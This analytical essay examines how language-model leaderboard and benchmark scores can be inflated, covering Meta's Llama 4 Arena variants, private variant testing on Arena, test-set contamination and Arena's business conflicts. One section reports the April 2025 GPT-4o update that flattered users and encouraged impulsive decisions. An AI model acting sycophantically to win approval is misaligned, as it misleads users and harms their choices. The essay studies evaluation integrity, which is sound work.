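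Longer reasoning usually raises scores. A model that works through a physics question can derive an answer it could not recall, or rule out three of the options. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model scored 66.9 on MMLU, and its reasoning version scored 77.9 after RLVR. The two figures come from different set-ups, so the 11-point difference does not isolate the effect of longer reasoning. But the last 3.1 points came during RLVR, which rewards successful answers and provides no new text to learn facts from, so the model had probably become better at using information learned earlier in training.

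The same mechanism may explain some of Tülu 3's gain on MMLU. If DPO taught the model to explain its reasoning more fully, its score would rise much more on a version of MMLU that lets it write before answering than on one that only compares the probabilities it assigns to the options. Running both versions before and after tuning would test this. Researchers could also publish the share of refusals and unreadable answers beside each score, which takes no extra work because the scoring program already has to handle them.

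## How developers have optimised for public leaderboards

Commercial developers rarely publish controlled comparisons like those researchers run on small models. But in April 2025, two versions of the same Meta model appeared on Arena within days of each other, one of them tuned to appeal to the people who vote there.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, a large open model, with an Arena rating of 1,417, second to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its announcement credited the rating to an "experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one Meta released. The software developer Simon Willison missed that phrase at first and later corrected his post, *Initial impressions of Llama 4*. When LMArena tested the released model, it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

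LMArena also published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version, whose answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference, and promised to update its own rules.

Arena's style correction explains only a little of the gap, since it moved the experimental version from second place to fifth, still far above 32nd. The rest could come from better content or from things the correction didn't measure, such as a warmer tone. The 30-place fall also exaggerates the difference in rating, because many models had nearly the same rating. The Decoder points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked below the older Qwen 2.5.

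Artificial Analysis gave the released model 49 points, later revised to 50, on an index of seven standard benchmarks, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and slightly behind DeepSeek V3, which scored 53. Without the same scores for the experimental version, we cannot tell whether tuning for votes made the model more or less capable.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets and attributed the uneven quality users reported to services that had not yet set the model up properly. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Each score reported this way can be accurate even if no single model available to users achieves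 them all.

### Testing many versions in private

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names and see their ratings before deciding which to release. Singh and colleagues sampled battles between January and March 2025 to measure how much developers used this option. They identified 27 private models from Meta, all in the month before the Llama 4 launch, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate image leaderboard. The startup Reka had one private model, and academic laboratories had none.

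Only the version that a developer releases gets a public score. The developer can therefore choose the highest of many ratings, and part of what makes it the highest is luck. If a model plays $n$ battles against equally strong opponents whose ratings are already known, the standard error of its own rating is about

$$s \approx \frac{400}{\ln 10} \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

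That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires, and 6.3 after 3,000. Now suppose a developer enters $N$ identical copies of a model and publishes only the best result. As when a researcher publishes the best of several benchmark runs, the expected bonus is the noise $s$ times the average maximum of $N$ random draws, here called $E_N$:

| Identical copies tested | $E_N$ | Bonus with 1,000 votes each | Bonus with 3,000 votes each |
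|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

For comparison, 34 points separated first place from fifteenth in November 2026.

Real variants differ, and some of the winner's lead is then genuine. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of $\tau$, the expected lead of the highest-scoring one over the average is

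$$E_N\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}, \quad\text{of which the share}\quad \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\quad\text{is real}$$

With ten variants and $\tau = s = 11$, the winner appears 24 points better than average but is really only 12 points better. The other 12 would disappear with new votes. The real 12-point advantage reflects what Arena's voters like, so a developer who picks among ten variants this way will tend to release the one whose manner suits those voters, even without training on any Arena data.

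Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from Cohere, on Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That 38-point gap is slightly larger than the margin of error for a difference between two scores, which is about 34, so some of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

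Private testing also gives developers data, because a developer that serves its own model receives every prompt visitors send to it, and each extra variant attracts more. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. In their sample, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for one from Reka.

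This access is useful because, in the same paper, training on Arena conversations more than doubled a small model's win rate on Arena-Hard. How much the large companies trained on such data is unknown.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies on Arena. They disclose that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in battles less often than proprietary ones. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to check their interpretation, but the count of private models doesn't depend on that interpretation.

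### Arena's reply and its new rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects much of this. It notes that the rules had allowed private tests since March 2024 and that any developer could use them. By its count, Cohere had tested nine unreleased models, including vision models, since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. But private testing still favours companies that can afford to build dozens of variants.

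Some of the disagreement is about which models count as open. LMArena objects to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gives 40.9% instead, but the lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% that Singh and colleagues estimate for other models with downloadable weights gives 38.5%, close to LMArena's figure.

LMArena has the better case on the size of the selection bonus. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer testing many variants, and they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. LMArena answers that the result depends on how widely the simulated ratings vary, which the researchers chose. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require ratings with a standard deviation of 27 points, more than twice the noise from 1,000 votes. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close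 to the 14 in the table above.

LMArena also correctly points out that the two identical Aya models had overlapping margins of error, which means the 17-point gap between them is ordinary noise. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that can publish the higher of two results benefits from noise. LMArena's stronger argument is that new votes after release gradually remove that benefit.

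Since September 2025, if a developer tested a model anonymously before release, Arena has marked the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Its first plan covered only cases with more than ten variants tested in parallel. The rule doesn't specify how many votes are enough or whether the earlier votes still count. If they do, the bonus from picking the top-scoring variant shrinks only in proportion to the earlier votes' share of the total. For the best of 27 identical copies with 3,000 votes each, it would fall from 13 points to about 8 after 2,000 new votes, and to about 1 after 27,000.

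Arena has also written a rule for cases like Maverick. A developer can now have a score listed at launch, before the model is available elsewhere, if it promises a public release within two weeks and confirms in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released one. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows that this rule was in force by April 2026. That version of the policy still let developers choose the system prompt for their public models on Arena, and a system prompt can change a model's style without any training. The option no longer appears in the later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

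Singh and colleagues had made five proposals, and Arena has adopted some of them in part:

| Proposal | Arena's policy in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers receive private results, and only released models get a public score |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Multiple variants allowed, as far as Arena's system can handle them |
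| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose models for battles by how uncertain their ratings are | Public models usually have an equal chance, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Public list |

The last proposal responded to a finding by Singh and colleagues that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena listed only 47 as retired.

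The remaining dispute is about disclosure. LMArena's first reply stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objects that this misses the main point, since the unpublished scores make cherry-picking possible. He would like a footnote on each leading model stating how many variants its developer tested and how they scored. A reader could then use the number of variants to estimate the bonus from a table like the one above.

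### When users liked a worse model

User approval can also steer training directly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably increased the sycophancy because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not measure how much each change contributed.

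OpenAI released the update because tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. A few expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the launch process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI has since called the release the wrong decision and said that it will block a launch over such problems even when user tests look good.

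The GPT‑4o case involved no public leaderboard, but ChatGPT's feedback buttons share a weakness with Arena's votes, because both record what people think of an answer just after reading it. OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who asks whether to resign by text message may enjoy being told that it is a bold move and regret the advice a week later. Arena's voters, unlike ChatGPT's users, see a second answer beside the first, which makes excessive praise easier to notice if the other answer is sober.

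### Test questions in the training data

A leaderboard score can also rise unintentionally if test questions end up in the training data. This contamination happens easily because developers assemble their data from many public collections, which include material from one another.

*Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on the open models of that name, describes a way to detect test questions in training data. The team searched for runs of eight tokens shared between training prompts and test questions. A test question counted as overlapping if such runs covered more than half of its tokens and all came from the same training example. The team considered a dataset contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of any test, and removed either the whole dataset or the matching examples. It deleted 11.3% of one collection of maths problems this way. Repeated rounds of cleaning lowered the models'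 average scores slightly.

UltraFeedback, the preference data behind many DPO experiments, was among the datasets the team had to clean. Its overlap with TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, is especially large. In *MAPES*, Kim and Lee (2026) found 747 of the test's 817 questions word for word in the full version of UltraFeedback. The dataset's creators had checked for overlap with three test sets, including AlpacaEval, and removed 48 examples. *UltraFeedback* (2023) states that they did not check other benchmarks thoroughly and advises users to do so before training.

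The overlap of more than 90% seems to have had little effect on scores. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that DPO training on only the 811 UltraFeedback examples with TruthfulQA prompts lowered the truthfulness score from 56.6 to 55.7, while training on the whole dataset raised it to 69.3. Training on several parts of the dataset without those prompts also raised it. The 811 examples may simply be too few to matter, though 2,339 examples from another source raised the score to 60.8. Kim and Lee also found that their model scored about as well on the 241 TruthfulQA questions missing from its training pool as on the whole test.

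The Tülu 3 models provide another check, because their version of UltraFeedback had the overlapping prompts removed. DPO still raised the 8-billion-parameter model's TruthfulQA score from 46.8 to 56.1 and the 70-billion-parameter model's from 55.7 to 67.9. On PopQA, which tests recall of facts, the smaller model stayed at 29.3 and the larger one fell from 48.6 to 46.3. Preference tuning evidently made the models better at avoiding popular errors without teaching them more facts or showing them the test questions.

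A search for shared runs of tokens also misses new prompts written deliberately to train what a benchmark tests. To improve precise instruction following, the Tülu 3 team had GPT-4o write nearly 30,000 new prompts covering all 25 of IFEval's constraint types. When the team left out this data and its other synthetic data for maths and code, the small model's IFEval score after SFT fell from 72.8 to 53.6, while its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 12.4 to 13.5. *Tulu 3* describes the method openly, and training a skill that users want is legitimate, but a reader who sees only that the data passed a contamination check could easily mistake the gain for a general one.

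### Arena's paying customers

Arena began as a research project at Berkeley and is now a company that earns money from the developers it ranks. In September 2025 it started selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives model developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how users respond to their models. In June 2026 Arena announced that revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this had more than tripled since December. The income depends on how much customers use the service, so it could fall quickly if a few large customers left. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion.

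Selling evaluations to developers gives Arena a conflict of interest, because it needs the business of companies for which it sets the rules on private testing, retirement and sampling. This does not show that anyone can buy a higher rank. Voters don't know which models they are comparing, and Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its data. Arena also has a commercial reason to stay honest, since developers would pay much less for evaluations that nobody trusted. Private testing was common before the paid service existed, and Arena had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models by April 2025.

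Arena's business makes it more likely that a high rating reflects careful tuning for its voters. Customers pay to learn what those voters like and can use the answer in the next round of training. Arena also gives developers conversations from private tests to help them improve their models, and its rules allow unreleased models to take part in up to 80% of battles. AutoEval, which predicts the votes in under an hour, would shorten the cycle further for any developer with access to it. Such tuning can produce models that people enjoy more, and every vote behind the rating can be sincere.

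Published votes let outsiders check Arena's calculations, but they don't show how many versions a developer tried first. In an earlier policy, *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025. Even that would leave out the private ratings a developer saw before choosing which model to release.
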